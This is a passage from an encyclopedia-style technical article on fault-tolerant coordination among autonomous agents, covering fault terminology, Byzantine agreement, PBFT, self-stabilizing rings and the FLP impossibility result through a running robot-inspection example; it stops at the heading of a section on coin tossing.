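# Fault-tolerant coordination: how groups of autonomous agents detect failures, recover and keep working together

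## Faults, failures and recovery in a group of agents

Fault-tolerant coordination is the study of how a group of autonomous agents keeps working together after something goes wrong with one or more of them. An agent is a robot, vehicle or program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions. The subject grew out of fault-tolerant computing and distributed computing. In fault-tolerant computing, engineers have built reliable machines from unreliable parts since the late 1940s. Distributed computing is the theory of programs that run on separate computers and communicate only by sending messages.

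Most of the vocabulary comes from those older fields, and specialists use it inconsistently. What one calls a "failure", another calls a "fault" and a third calls an "error". An example helps to distinguish the terms. Four inspection robots share a map of a building and divide its north, east, south and west wings among themselves, one wing each. Each robot drives through its wing, photographs the pipes, marks each finished room on the map and sends that change to the other three. A robot that finishes early takes over rooms from a slower one.

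### From fault to failure

Suppose a tyre on the north robot has worn smooth. The worn tyre is a fault, the defect or event that starts the trouble. On carpet it has no effect, and the fault stays dormant. On wet tiles the wheel slips, and the robot's computed position drifts two metres from its true one. The wrong position is an error, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. The robot has not failed yet, since it might still correct its position from a landmark. If it does not, it photographs room 13 twice and marks room 14 as inspected. This is a failure, because the service the robot delivers to the team is no longer correct.

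These definitions come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), the standard reference on the terms. In their account, the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the chain continues from the robot to the team. The false mark is a fault for the team and puts an error into the shared map. The team fails when it reports the building as inspected while a pipe in room 14 is leaking. The chain can be broken at any link, for example by having a second robot compare photographs.

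Where the chain begins depends on who is asking. A repair shop would name the tyre, a software developer the missing landmark check.

### What can go wrong with one robot

The simplest case is a crash failure, as when the south robot's battery dies and the robot does nothing more. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) defines a milder version, the fail-stop failure, in which the component first enters a state that lets the others detect the failure, and then stops. A robot that transmits a shutdown notice as its battery runs out is fail-stop. A fall down the stairs probably isn't a fail-stop failure, because the robot is unlikely to signal the others before it stops.

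Messages can also be lost or delayed. The east robot reports scaffolding across a stairwell, but the radio drops the message and the west robot plans a route up those stairs. Or the message arrives forty seconds late, when the west robot has already set out. Cristian and Fetzer (1999), in *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, call the lost message an omission failure and the late one a performance failure. A message is late only relative to a deadline, so their model gives every process a clock and every service a time limit. Without clocks, a process cannot tell a crashed peer from a very slow one.

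Potiron, Taillibert and El Fallah Seghrouchni, in *A New Performative for Handling Lack of Answers of Autonomous Agents* (2009), describe the "empty mailbox problem", in which an agent waits for a reply that never comes. The message may have been lost or the other agent may have crashed, but an autonomous agent may also have chosen not to answer. The paper calls this choice a behavioural fault, which can occur even when nothing is broken.

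In a partial failure an agent loses some abilities but keeps acting and communicating. The east robot's camera clouds over while its motors and radio still work, so it goes on claiming rooms and marking them as inspected. This can do more damage than a crash, because the others would take over the rooms of a robot that had visibly stopped; research on robot swarms later ran into exactly this difficulty. The clouded camera is also a silent failure, one that produces no error signal when it happens. (Avižienis and colleagues call that "unsignaled" and keep "silent" for a component that delivers nothing at all.)

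The worst case is the Byzantine fault, in which an agent behaves arbitrarily, by malfunction or by design. A memory defect could make the west robot report to the north robot that the boiler room is finished and to the south robot that it is not. Each report looks normal on its own. Schneider advises designers of life-critical systems to plan for Byzantine behaviour, since a design that assumes milder faults may fail when that assumption is wrong. For most applications he considers the fail-stop assumption sufficient. Tolerating Byzantine faults takes considerably more members. Without signed messages, agreement requires more than three times as many members as there are Byzantine ones, so a group of four robots can tolerate one.

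### When every robot works but the plans disagree

A team can also fail when each robot acts correctly on the information it has. This is called a coordination fault, and it lies in the relation between the agents. For example, the north and east robots both need a narrow corridor. The north robot claims it, but the east robot never receives the claim, and the two enter from opposite ends.

Ordinary diagnosis simulates a component from its inputs and compares the result with what the component did. In *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures*, Kalech and Kaminka (2005) explain that this works poorly when the decisive input is a message that never arrived, because the diagnosing program has no record of it. They instead write rules about pairs of actions. A concurrence rule requires two actions to occur together, and a mutual-exclusion rule forbids it. In their example, two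 scout robots must both search or both wait, and a paramedic robot must not treat a casualty while the scouts are still searching. A program can then establish that coordination has failed from the robots' current actions alone.

Identifying the faulty agents is harder. In an example with six agents, five pairs break a rule, and at least one agent in each pair must be at fault. Three minimal sets of faulty agents could explain this: agents 1 and 2; agents 1, 3 and 5; or agents 2, 4 and 6. Changing the actions of either three-agent set could satisfy all the rules, but changing only those of agents 1 and 2 could not, so the smallest set is a poor guess even though it is the natural one.

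### The stages of recovery

Recovery in a group has up to six stages: detect that something is wrong, identify the faulty member, isolate it, compensate for its absence, restore correct information, and reintegrate the member once it works again.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) shows how the early stages work in a simulation of four robots with differing abilities and three tasks to cover. The detector tracks the fraction of its task each robot has completed, from 0 to 1. A Kalman filter, which updates its estimate with each measurement, predicts the next one. The detector squares the difference between prediction and measurement, then divides the result by the variance it expects. A large value or a long stall counts as a trigger. After several triggers in a row, the robot's label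 changes from "healthy" to "suspect", and after a longer run it changes to "fault".

Requiring more triggers in a row before declaring a fault reduces false alarms but slows detection. If chance alone produces a trigger in 5 percent of readings, and errors in successive readings are independent, requiring three in a row cuts the rate to about 1 in 8,000 and adds a delay of two readings. When a robot loses radio contact, the filter's uncertainty grows until the detector suspends new fault verdicts. This avoids declaring a healthy robot faulty, but in the simulations outages of tens of readings delayed detection substantially. A progress measure that counted finished rooms would miss the east robot's clouded camera, because that robot still marks rooms at the normal pace.

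Identification means finding out which member is at fault and what is wrong with it. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* separates this step from detection, using "detection" for noticing a deviation from normal behaviour and "diagnosis" for looking for the root cause. Different faults disturb different measurements, which helps with diagnosis. For example, a slipping wheel makes the position estimate inaccurate but doesn't blur the photographs.

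Isolating a member means stopping it from affecting the work. In the system built by Cline and colleagues, the allocator, the program that assigns tasks, penalizes suspect robots so that it uses one only when no healthier robot will do. It bars a robot from critical tasks only after confirming a fault. Excluding every suspect at once could leave a task with no robot to do it. Schneider points out that removing a healthy member has the same effect on the group as that member failing.

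After a fault, the other robots compensate. Cline and colleagues' allocator penalizes every change of assignment, which keeps one fault from changing the whole team's assignments. It can reassign a task only to a robot able to do it, and in their standard set-up only one of the three tasks had a second capable robot.

A group can restore its shared information by returning to a saved earlier state or by moving to a new state without detected errors. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell call these "rollback" and "rollforward" in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*. The inspection team could roll back to a copy of the map saved before the north robot's wheel began to slip, or roll forward by inspecting the doubtful rooms again. Rolling back the map does not restore the robots' earlier positions or battery charge.

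Reintegrating a repaired robot is difficult because the map it needs changes while a teammate is sending it. In Schneider's procedure, the sender also passes on new updates until the returning member receives them directly. If members can fail only by stopping, a copy from one of them is enough. If up to *t* members may be Byzantine, the returning member needs *t* + 1 identical copies. With *t* = 1, our repaired robot would wait for two matching maps before trusting either.

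Some faults don't need all six stages. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) separates temporary disruptions, such as sensor outages and communication delays, from permanent failures, such as a broken actuator or a lost robot. Retrying may be enough for a temporary fault. In Potiron and colleagues' method, the waiting agent sends one more message containing the original request and a note that no answer came. In their tests with lost messages, this worked if the fault had passed by the second attempt. Otherwise, the agent had to find another partner or plan.

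### Safety, liveness and what survives a fault

Through all this, a group must preserve two kinds of property: safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999), gives the example of a road junction, where safety requires that no two traffic lights show green at once and liveness requires that every waiting car eventually gets across. For the inspection team, "two robots never enter the same narrow corridor" is a safety property and "every room is eventually inspected by some robot" is a liveness property.

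Safety and progress need different evidence. A single collision proves that the team was unsafe, but waiting for any finite time cannot prove that the team will never finish. The two goals can also conflict. Four robots that never leave their chargers are safe in the corridor, but they don't complete any inspections.

Gärtner derives the forms of fault tolerance by asking which of the two properties still holds when faults of a given class occur.

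| | Liveness holds | Liveness may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety holds** | Masking: a spare robot takes over and the inspection continues correctly | Fail-safe: all robots stop where they are and wait for an operator |
| **Safety may be lost** | Non-masking: the map is wrong for a while, then the robots correct it and finish | No fault tolerance |

The table is based on two sets of states. The inner set contains the legal states, those of normal operation. The outer set contains every state the system can reach when the expected faults occur. A program tolerates those faults if they never take it outside the outer set and its ordinary actions return it to the inner set once the faults stop. Gärtner's smallest example is a program that switches a variable between 1 and 2. A fault sets the variable to 0, and a repair rule changes 0 to 1. The program tolerates this fault, but a fault that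 set the variable to 3 would leave it stuck, because no rule covers 3. In masking, the two sets are the same, so no expected fault takes the program out of its legal states.

Masking is the most desirable form and takes the most resources. One system can offer different forms for different faults. For example, the ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket masked a single component failure but stopped in a safe state after two in succession, because protecting the cargo and the launch site mattered more than launching. Non-masking recovery suits cases where masking takes too many resources or is provably impossible, provided that wrong output is tolerable in the meantime. This makes it acceptable for mapping but not for avoiding collisions.

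The term "fail-safe" has two meanings here. Avižienis and colleagues apply it to a system whose failures are all, to an acceptable extent, minor, and they define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. Gärtner applies it to a system that maintains the safety property its designers specified, whether or not a violation would be catastrophic.

### Why copies help only if they fail separately

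Gärtner also argues that no fault tolerance is possible without redundancy, meaning states or actions that the system would not need if nothing ever went wrong. A spare robot is redundancy in space, and a repeated message is redundancy in time. Redundancy alone is not sufficient, and its loss can go unnoticed. If spares replace failed robots without any report, the team appears to work normally until the last spare is gone, so practical designs combine masking with detection.

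Voting is a common way to use redundancy. Schneider shows that in a group of 2*t* + 1 replicas, or copies of the same service, the correct replicas can outvote *t* faulty ones, provided that each fault affects only one replica. Suppose three robots read the same pressure gauge and vote on whether the pressure is too high, and each errs with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong with probability 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a single robot.

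If there is also a 5 percent chance that all three robots err together, perhaps because they run the same image-recognition software and glare on the dial makes the software misread it, the probability of a wrong majority rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.077. Part of that rise comes from each robot being wrong more often. But even if the separate errors become rarer, so that each robot is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, the majority is wrong with probability 0.058, about twice the 0.028 for independent errors.

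With the 5 percent common cause, adding more robots barely helps. Using five voters lowers the error only from 0.077 to 0.058, and no number of voters can bring it below 0.05. If the voters were independent, using five would lower the error from 0.028 to below 0.009.

Such common-cause failures limit what copying can achieve. Identical copies protect against a dead battery or a broken wheel, as long as the hardware fails independently, but a repeatable mistake in shared software can affect every copy. To guard against such mistakes, Avižienis and colleagues prescribe design diversity, meaning separate designs and implementations of the same function. Dionysius Lardner recommended a similar check in 1834, with separate people doing the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Separate designs can still fail together, because faults with unrelated causes sometimes produce the same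 wrong answer.

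## Agreement when some members are faulty (from 1974)

In the early 1970s, programmers kept cooperating processes consistent by testing each critical step and delaying it if it would put the system into an illegitimate state. The test was easy when all the processes shared one memory, but without shared memory each process could read only its own state and the states of a few neighbours. If an error put such a system into an illegitimate state, it usually stayed there. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, Dijkstra (1974) published the first designs that always return to a legitimate state.

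### A ring that corrects itself

Dijkstra called a system self-stabilizing if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves from any starting state, whichever of the permitted moves comes next each time. His simplest example is a ring of machines numbered from 0 to *N*. Each machine stores a whole number from 0 to *K* − 1, where *K* is larger than *N*, and can read the number of its left neighbour. The left neighbour of machine 0 is machine *N*. A machine is "privileged" when its rule permits a move:

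- Machine 0 is privileged when its number equals that of machine *N*. Its move is to add 1, going back to 0 after *K* − 1.
- Every other machine is privileged when its number differs from its left neighbour's. Its move is to copy that number.

A state is legitimate when exactly one machine is privileged. The privilege then travels around the ring like a token, and a team of robots could use it as permission to enter a narrow corridor. Suppose that a fault has scrambled the numbers in a ring of three machines with *K* = 3:

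| Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2 | Privileged machines | Machine that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |

More than one robot could enter the corridor in the first two states, but only one can from the third state on. This is non-masking recovery, and it works without any machine detecting that something is wrong.

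The ring cannot stop, because if machines 1 to *N* all match their left neighbours, every number is equal and machine 0 may move. The number of privileges cannot grow, because a machine that moves loses its own privilege and can create one only in its right neighbour. The number of privileges falls to one because machines 1 to *N* cannot hold all *K* numbers between them. Machine 0 counts upward until it reaches a number that none of them holds, and it cannot move again until machine *N* holds that number too. By then every machine in between has copied it, so all the numbers are equal and only machine 0 is privileged.

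Machine 0 needs its own rule because identical machines cannot solve the problem in general, as the earlier note *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973) explains. In a ring of four identical machines where opposite ones hold the same number, a scheduler could always run opposite machines one after the other. They would stay alike, and the ring would never settle on a single privilege.

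Dijkstra left open whether self-stabilization was useful for robustness or merely an intriguing problem, though he had heard that one system with two computers adopted the first design within weeks. The guarantee holds only if every machine follows its rule again once the corruption is over. If a machine stops for good, the privilege never gets past it, and a machine that keeps writing arbitrary numbers can disturb the ring indefinitely.

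### Three clocks on an aircraft

Non-masking recovery is unsuitable for flight control, where even brief wrong output can be dangerous. In the 1970s NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with greatly reduced stability margins, which meant they would need continuous computer corrections to fly safely. The probability of computer failure had to stay below one in a billion per hour during a ten-hour flight. Testing cannot confirm a rate that low, so the designers had to prove it mathematically.

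*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a fault-tolerant computer designed by the research institute SRI International. The name stands for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. Several processors, typically three, ran each critical task, and each wrote its results only to its own memory. A processor that needed a result read all the copies and took the majority value. If the copies differed, it recorded an error. A supervising program used these records to identify the faulty unit and move its tasks elsewhere, after which the system could withstand another failure.

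The processors had to keep their clocks within about 50 microseconds of one another. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which read the other two and set itself to the median of the three values. With one faulty clock, the median should be either a correct value or a value between two correct ones, provided that both good clocks read the same value from the faulty one. Suppose instead that clock A ticks slightly before clock B, and the faulty clock C sends a degraded pulse that A registers just before its own tick and B registers just after its own. Each good clock's own value is then the median of its three, so neither makes a correction, and they drift apart until the system fails.

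The SIFT team could not dismiss such a fault as far-fetched, because their proof could exclude only behaviour they could show to be sufficiently improbable. They also found that no other algorithm for three clocks would work if the faulty one could behave arbitrarily. Four clocks were enough to tolerate one faulty clock, provided that each also obtained the readings the others had taken.

In 1980 Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that the problem affects any value that processors must agree on, not just clock readings. Until then, engineers had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one. By Lamport's account, colleagues on SIFT formulated the problem before he joined SRI. Shostak found the four-processor solution and the general impossibility result, and Pease extended the solution to more faults.

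### The Byzantine generals

Lamport had noticed how much attention Dijkstra's puzzle about dining philosophers received, and concluded that a problem needs a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, therefore imagine generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger, while some of them may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the other generals, the lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

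- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sends.

In a computer, the commander might be a radar and the lieutenants might be the processors that use its reading. If every member has a value to contribute, the group runs the procedure once per member, with that member as commander.

Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "The commander said retreat." IC2 requires the first lieutenant to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports the order to retreat. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he must attack in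 this case too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which violates IC1.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper.

The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose six generals could cope with two traitors. Three generals could then each play two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, which the six-general method tolerates by assumption. The three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any group of 3*m* or fewer generals with *m* traitors, so the minimum is 3*m* + 1.

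Accepting approximate agreement doesn't lower this number. If three generals could agree on an attack time to within ten minutes despite a traitor, the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times would differ by at most ten minutes, so they could never make opposite decisions. The three generals would then have reached exact agreement despite a traitor, which is impossible.

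### Four members, one of them faulty

The algorithm for four generals and one traitor, OM(1), assumes that messages between loyal generals arrive unaltered, that a receiver knows who sent each message, and that a missing message is detectable. "OM" stands for "oral message", one whose sender can put anything in it. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
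2. Each lieutenant relays that order to the other two.
3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the three orders received, or retreats if there is no majority.

In the first run below, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but lieutenant 3 is a traitor who relays "retreat". In the second run, the commander is the traitor and sends different orders.

| Run | Lieutenant | From the commander | From the other two | Decision |
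|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 faulty | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander faulty | 1 | attack | retreat, attack | attack |
| | 2 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |
| | 3 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |

In the first run, the two loyal lieutenants outvote the false report. In the second run, the commander sends contradictory orders, but the three lieutenants exchange the orders they received, so they all have the same set and reach the same decision.

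The algorithm handles more traitors by calling itself. In OM(2), each lieutenant relays the commander's order by acting as commander in a run of OM(1). OM(3) uses OM(2) in the same way, and so on.

Processors can agree on a wrong input, as when a radar sends them all the same wrong distance. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend using several separate input devices for important values, in addition to the agreement procedure. Connecting the processors to a device by a shared wire cannot replace the procedure, because a faulty device can send a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

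### What signatures change

The impossibility argument depends on a traitor's ability to lie about what someone else said. Signatures remove that ability if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals can then cope with one traitor. A traitorous commander might sign "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. Once the lieutenants exchange these orders, each holds two conflicting orders that only the commander could have signed, so both know the commander is the traitor. They then follow the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. A traitorous lieutenant cannot forge the commander's signature on a false order.

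With signed messages, the method for passing on one commander's order works for any number of traitors. A group that votes on its members' results still needs 2*m* + 1 members to tolerate *m* faulty ones, as in an ordinary majority vote. Without signatures, it needs 3*m* + 1.

Signatures that only have to guard against accidental faults can be simple. In one scheme from the 1982 paper, each processor has a secret odd number. It signs a message, encoded as a whole number, by multiplying the message by the secret number and keeping the remainder after division by a large power of two. If that power is 2³², a random malfunction has about one chance in four billion of producing the right signature for a given message. Guarding against an intelligent attacker requires real cryptography. In his later notes on the 1980 paper, Lamport complained that most people had missed this distinction, so they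 rejected signatures as too resource-intensive and built systems with 3*m* + 1 processors where 2*m* + 1 would have been enough.

### From one order to a running service

The replicas of a computer service must all give the same answer to each request. State machine replication, which Schneider's 1990 paper described in general form, achieves this by starting all replicas in the same state and having them execute the same requests in the same order. Each operation must be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. The replicas must also agree on the order of requests. Suppose four computers each hold a copy of the inspection team's map, and two robots ask for room 14 at nearly the same moment. If the computers process the two requests in different orders, some copies will assign the room to one robot and some to the other.

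Earlier practical systems that did this despite Byzantine faults relied on known limits on message delay. An attacker could slow down a healthy replica until the others excluded it as faulty, which is generally easier than taking it over. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced a protocol, usually called PBFT, whose safety does not depend on timing. Its liveness requires only that message delays do not keep growing indefinitely. No method can guarantee agreement without some timing assumption, as the next section explains.

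The group needs 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* faulty ones. With *n* replicas in total, it must be able to proceed after *n* − *f* have answered, since the *f* faulty ones may never answer. But the missing answers may belong to correct replicas that are slow, in which case *f* of the answers received may be false. The correct answers, at least *n* − 2*f*, must still outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

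One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are its backups. A request passes through these steps:

1. The client sends the request to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives the request a sequence number and sends the number to the backups.
3. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepts the number announces this to all the other replicas. A replica counts the request as prepared when it has the primary's proposal and 2*f* matching announcements from backups.
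4. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request announces that as well. A replica executes the request once it has 2*f* + 1 matching commit messages, which may include its own, and has executed all requests with lower numbers.
5. The replicas reply directly to the client, which accepts a result when *f* + 1 of them have sent the same one. At least one of those replicas must be correct.

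The protocol is safe because its groups of 2*f* + 1 replicas overlap. Two such groups have 4*f* + 2 members in total, but there are only 3*f* + 1 replicas, so the groups share at least *f* + 1. At most *f* of these are faulty, so at least one correct replica is in both groups. With four replicas, for example, any two groups of three share at least two. If a faulty primary gives the number 7 to two different requests, they cannot both become prepared, because some correct replica would have to accept both, which a correct replica never does.

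The commit phase preserves the order of requests when the primary changes. If the primary fails to act on a request, the replicas suspect it and the next replica in turn takes over. By the time any correct replica executes a request, at least *f* + 1 correct replicas have prepared it. The new primary must gather reports from 2*f* + 1 replicas before it starts, including at least one of those *f* + 1, so the request keeps its number.

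Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system on this protocol. Without faults, it ran 3 percent slower than an ordinary unreplicated file system in a standard benchmark. In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Castro (2001) reported results ranging from 2 percent faster to 24 percent slower than unreplicated systems. The protocol doesn't prevent a compromised replica from leaking the data it holds, or a faulty client with write permission from filling a shared file with garbage.

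### Restoring replicas in time

The number *f* limits how many replicas may be faulty at once. A group of four can survive ten faults in a year if it repairs each one before the next occurs, but it can fail after two if the second occurs before the first is repaired.

Suppose each of four replicas has a 1 percent chance of becoming faulty in any week, independently of the others. Without repairs, the chance that at least two are faulty after twenty weeks is about 15 percent. If an operator restores all four at the end of every week, the group exceeds its limit of one faulty replica only if at least two become faulty in the same week. The chance of this happening at least once in twenty weeks is about 1.2 percent.

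Waiting for evidence of a fault is risky, because a Byzantine replica may behave correctly until its misbehaviour would do the most harm. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, therefore restored replicas on a schedule, whether or not they appeared faulty. Their system tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a "window of vulnerability". A shorter window gives more protection but means restoring replicas more often. In their experiments, even a small window had little effect on response times.

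A fixed schedule restores many healthy replicas and leaves some faulty ones in service until their turn comes. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) instead has a control agent on each computer decide when to restore its replica. The agent runs in a protected part of the computer that can crash but cannot send false messages. It cannot directly observe whether the replica is faulty, so it estimates the probability from the number of alerts a monitoring program raises.

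The model assigns a penalty of 0.2 per time step for leaving a faulty replica in service and 1 for restoring a healthy one. It adds a further penalty whenever more than *f* replicas are faulty or under repair, so restoring too many at once can interrupt the service just as faults can. A healthy replica has a 5 percent chance of failing in each step, plus 5 percentage points for every faulty replica it depends on, so failures can spread.

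Choosing the best set of replicas to restore means comparing 2^*N* combinations for *N* replicas, or more than a billion for 30. Hammar and Li adapted a method called multiagent rollout, in which the agents decide one after another. Each agent compares "restore" with "wait" by simulating the next few steps. It takes the earlier agents' choices as given and assumes that everyone else follows a base rule of restoring a replica when the estimated probability of a fault exceeds 0.9. This means comparing only two options per replica. In a faster "autonomous" version, all agents decide at once, each using a prediction of what the agents earlier in the order will choose.

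With 15 simulated replicas and a high penalty for interruptions, having agents decide in turn reduced the average cost from 311.4 under the base rule to 179.3. The autonomous version depended on how well agents predicted their peers. With 70 replicas, the cost rose from 413.2 under the base rule to 590.6 when agents predicted that their peers would follow that rule. The cost fell below that of the base rule when the predictions came from a neural network trained to imitate agents deciding in turn.

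Hammar and Li also tested the method on real servers with emulated crashes, attacks and outages. With ten replicas, a failed replica recovered in an average of 1.3 steps of 30 seconds each, compared with 15.1 steps when each replica was restored every 20 steps. The cost was 146 when the agents decided in turn, 173 for the autonomous version and 209 for the base rule. With 50 replicas, only the autonomous version was fast enough to run, and its cost was up to 45 percent lower than that of fixed schedules.

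These savings depend on the chosen penalties and on a very high failure rate. At 5 percent per 30-second step, even an isolated replica fails about every ten minutes on average. In a service whose replicas fail a few times a year, the agents would have far fewer faults to catch early, and false alarms would make up more of the total penalty.

### What masking costs

The most visible drawback is the number of members needed. Without signatures or protected hardware, masking each additional Byzantine fault takes three more members. Hammar and Li's system can tolerate faults in just under half its replicas, as long as a protected part of each computer never sends false information. Adding replicas to PBFT without raising *f*, the number of faults it is designed to tolerate, makes it slower and no more tolerant.

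The number of messages grows faster than the number of members. The oral-message algorithm sends 9 messages with four generals and one traitor, 156 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten and three, though a group can combine many of them. PBFT replicas exchange 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages to order one request, or 24 for four replicas, 180 for ten and 19,800 for a hundred. Agreement also takes longer with more traitors, because the generals' algorithms need *m* + 1 rounds of communication to cope with *m* of them. Lamport and Fischer, in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*, proved that milder failures require just as many rounds. Lamport, Shostak and Pease concluded that reliability against arbitrary faults seems "inherently expensive", and that only assumptions about the kind of fault can make it less so.

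Failures with a common cause can defeat all these designs. Wensley and colleagues assumed independent hardware faults when they calculated SIFT's reliability. They let the processors run slightly out of step, partly so that a brief electrical disturbance would be less likely to corrupt every copy of the same task. Castro and Liskov also assumed independence, and said that under deliberate attack it would require each replica to have different code, a different operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. Few organizations would pay for four versions of the same service, and independence is even harder to achieve when the members are copies of one language model.

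Larger groups can tolerate a flaw in one software version even with fewer versions than members. In Hammar and Li's testbed, each replica ran one of ten versions, chosen at random. With 50 replicas, a flaw in one version would affect about five of them, well below the limit of 24. A PBFT group of four can tolerate only one faulty replica, so a flaw shared by two would exceed its limit.

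## Telling a failed member from a slow one (from 1985)

The algorithms for the Byzantine generals assume that a general can detect a missing message. In practice this means waiting for a fixed time and then giving up on the sender, which is safe only if no message from an honest general can take longer. On a real network, congestion or an overloaded computer can delay a message past any limit the designers chose. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that when message delays have no upper limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group ever reaches a decision if even one member may crash.

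Most of the other assumptions make agreement easier. No member lies, and the network delivers every message unaltered and exactly once, though after any delay and in any order. The members choose between only two values, 0 and 1, and the protocol succeeds if even one member eventually decides. But the members have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time limits to identify a crashed peer.

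### How a group can stay undecided for ever

Suppose the four inspection robots vote on whether to continue (1) or return to their chargers (0), and a unanimous vote always wins. The group's state is "open" if it could still lead to either decision, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and "settled" if only one decision remains possible. The proof assumes that some protocol always reaches a decision even if one robot crashes, and derives a contradiction.

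At least one starting state must be open. Suppose instead that the starts with votes 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 were all settled. Each list differs from the one before it by one robot's vote, and the outcome would have to switch from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring lists, say 1000 and 1100. These differ only in the second robot's vote. If that robot crashes before sending anything, the other three have the same information in both cases and reach the same decision, so the two starts cannot have been settled on different values.

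From an open state, the network can always deliver a waiting message in a way that keeps the state open. Suppose instead that delivering a certain message *m* to robot B would settle the outcome no matter when it arrived. Because the state is open, *m* would have to settle it on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. Somewhere, a single other delivery, *m*′, would make the difference: *m* alone would settle the outcome on 0, but *m*′ followed by *m* would settle it on 1. There are two possibilities:

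- If *m*′ goes to a different robot, the order of the two deliveries makes no difference, because neither affects the other. The same final state would then be settled on both 0 and 1, which is impossible.
- If *m*′ also goes to B, let B pause. The other three robots cannot tell whether B has crashed, so they must decide without it. But B could still wake up and receive either *m* alone, which settles the outcome on 0, or *m*′ and then *m*, which settles it on 1. One of these contradicts the decision the others have already made.

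The network can therefore deliver each robot's oldest message in turn, timing each delivery so that the group's decision stays open. Every robot keeps working and every message arrives, yet no robot ever decides. The mere possibility of a crash allows this, because the protocol must be able to continue without any one robot.

### What the proof leaves open

Groups can still reach agreement despite this result. A group stays undecided only if messages arrive in an unlucky order at every stage, which is unlikely to continue for long on an ordinary network. A protocol can still ensure safety, meaning that no two members decide differently, but it cannot guarantee liveness, meaning that the group eventually decides.

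The timing of a crash also matters. Fischer and colleagues gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of members are alive at the start and none crashes during the run, even though nobody knows in advance which members are dead. Crashes during the run cause the difficulty. The database protocols of the time all seemed to have an interval in which one slow process could keep every other process waiting indefinitely, and the theorem showed that every asynchronous protocol for the task must have one.

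The paper concluded that designers needed either more realistic assumptions about timing or a less strict requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Other researchers were already working on both by 1985, because the authors had first presented the result in 1983.

### Limits that hold eventually

In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied networks that fall between having a known limit on message delays and having no limit at all. In one version, message delays have a limit but nobody knows what it is. In another, everyone knows the limit, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, as when a congested network recovers. Designers can't just guess a limit and treat every late member as faulty, because if the guess is too low, the whole group could soon look faulty.

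Their protocols never let two correct members decide differently, however late the messages are. They guarantee a decision only once the limit holds, and it has to hold only long enough for the group to finish. PBFT also relies on timing for liveness but not for safety.

This protection requires more members. If a known limit always holds, a group can tolerate any number of crashes, but under partial synchrony it needs 2*t* + 1 members to tolerate *t* of them. Tolerating *t* Byzantine members takes 3*t* + 1 with or without signatures, although signatures reduced the number needed in the Byzantine generals problem.

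### Tossing coins

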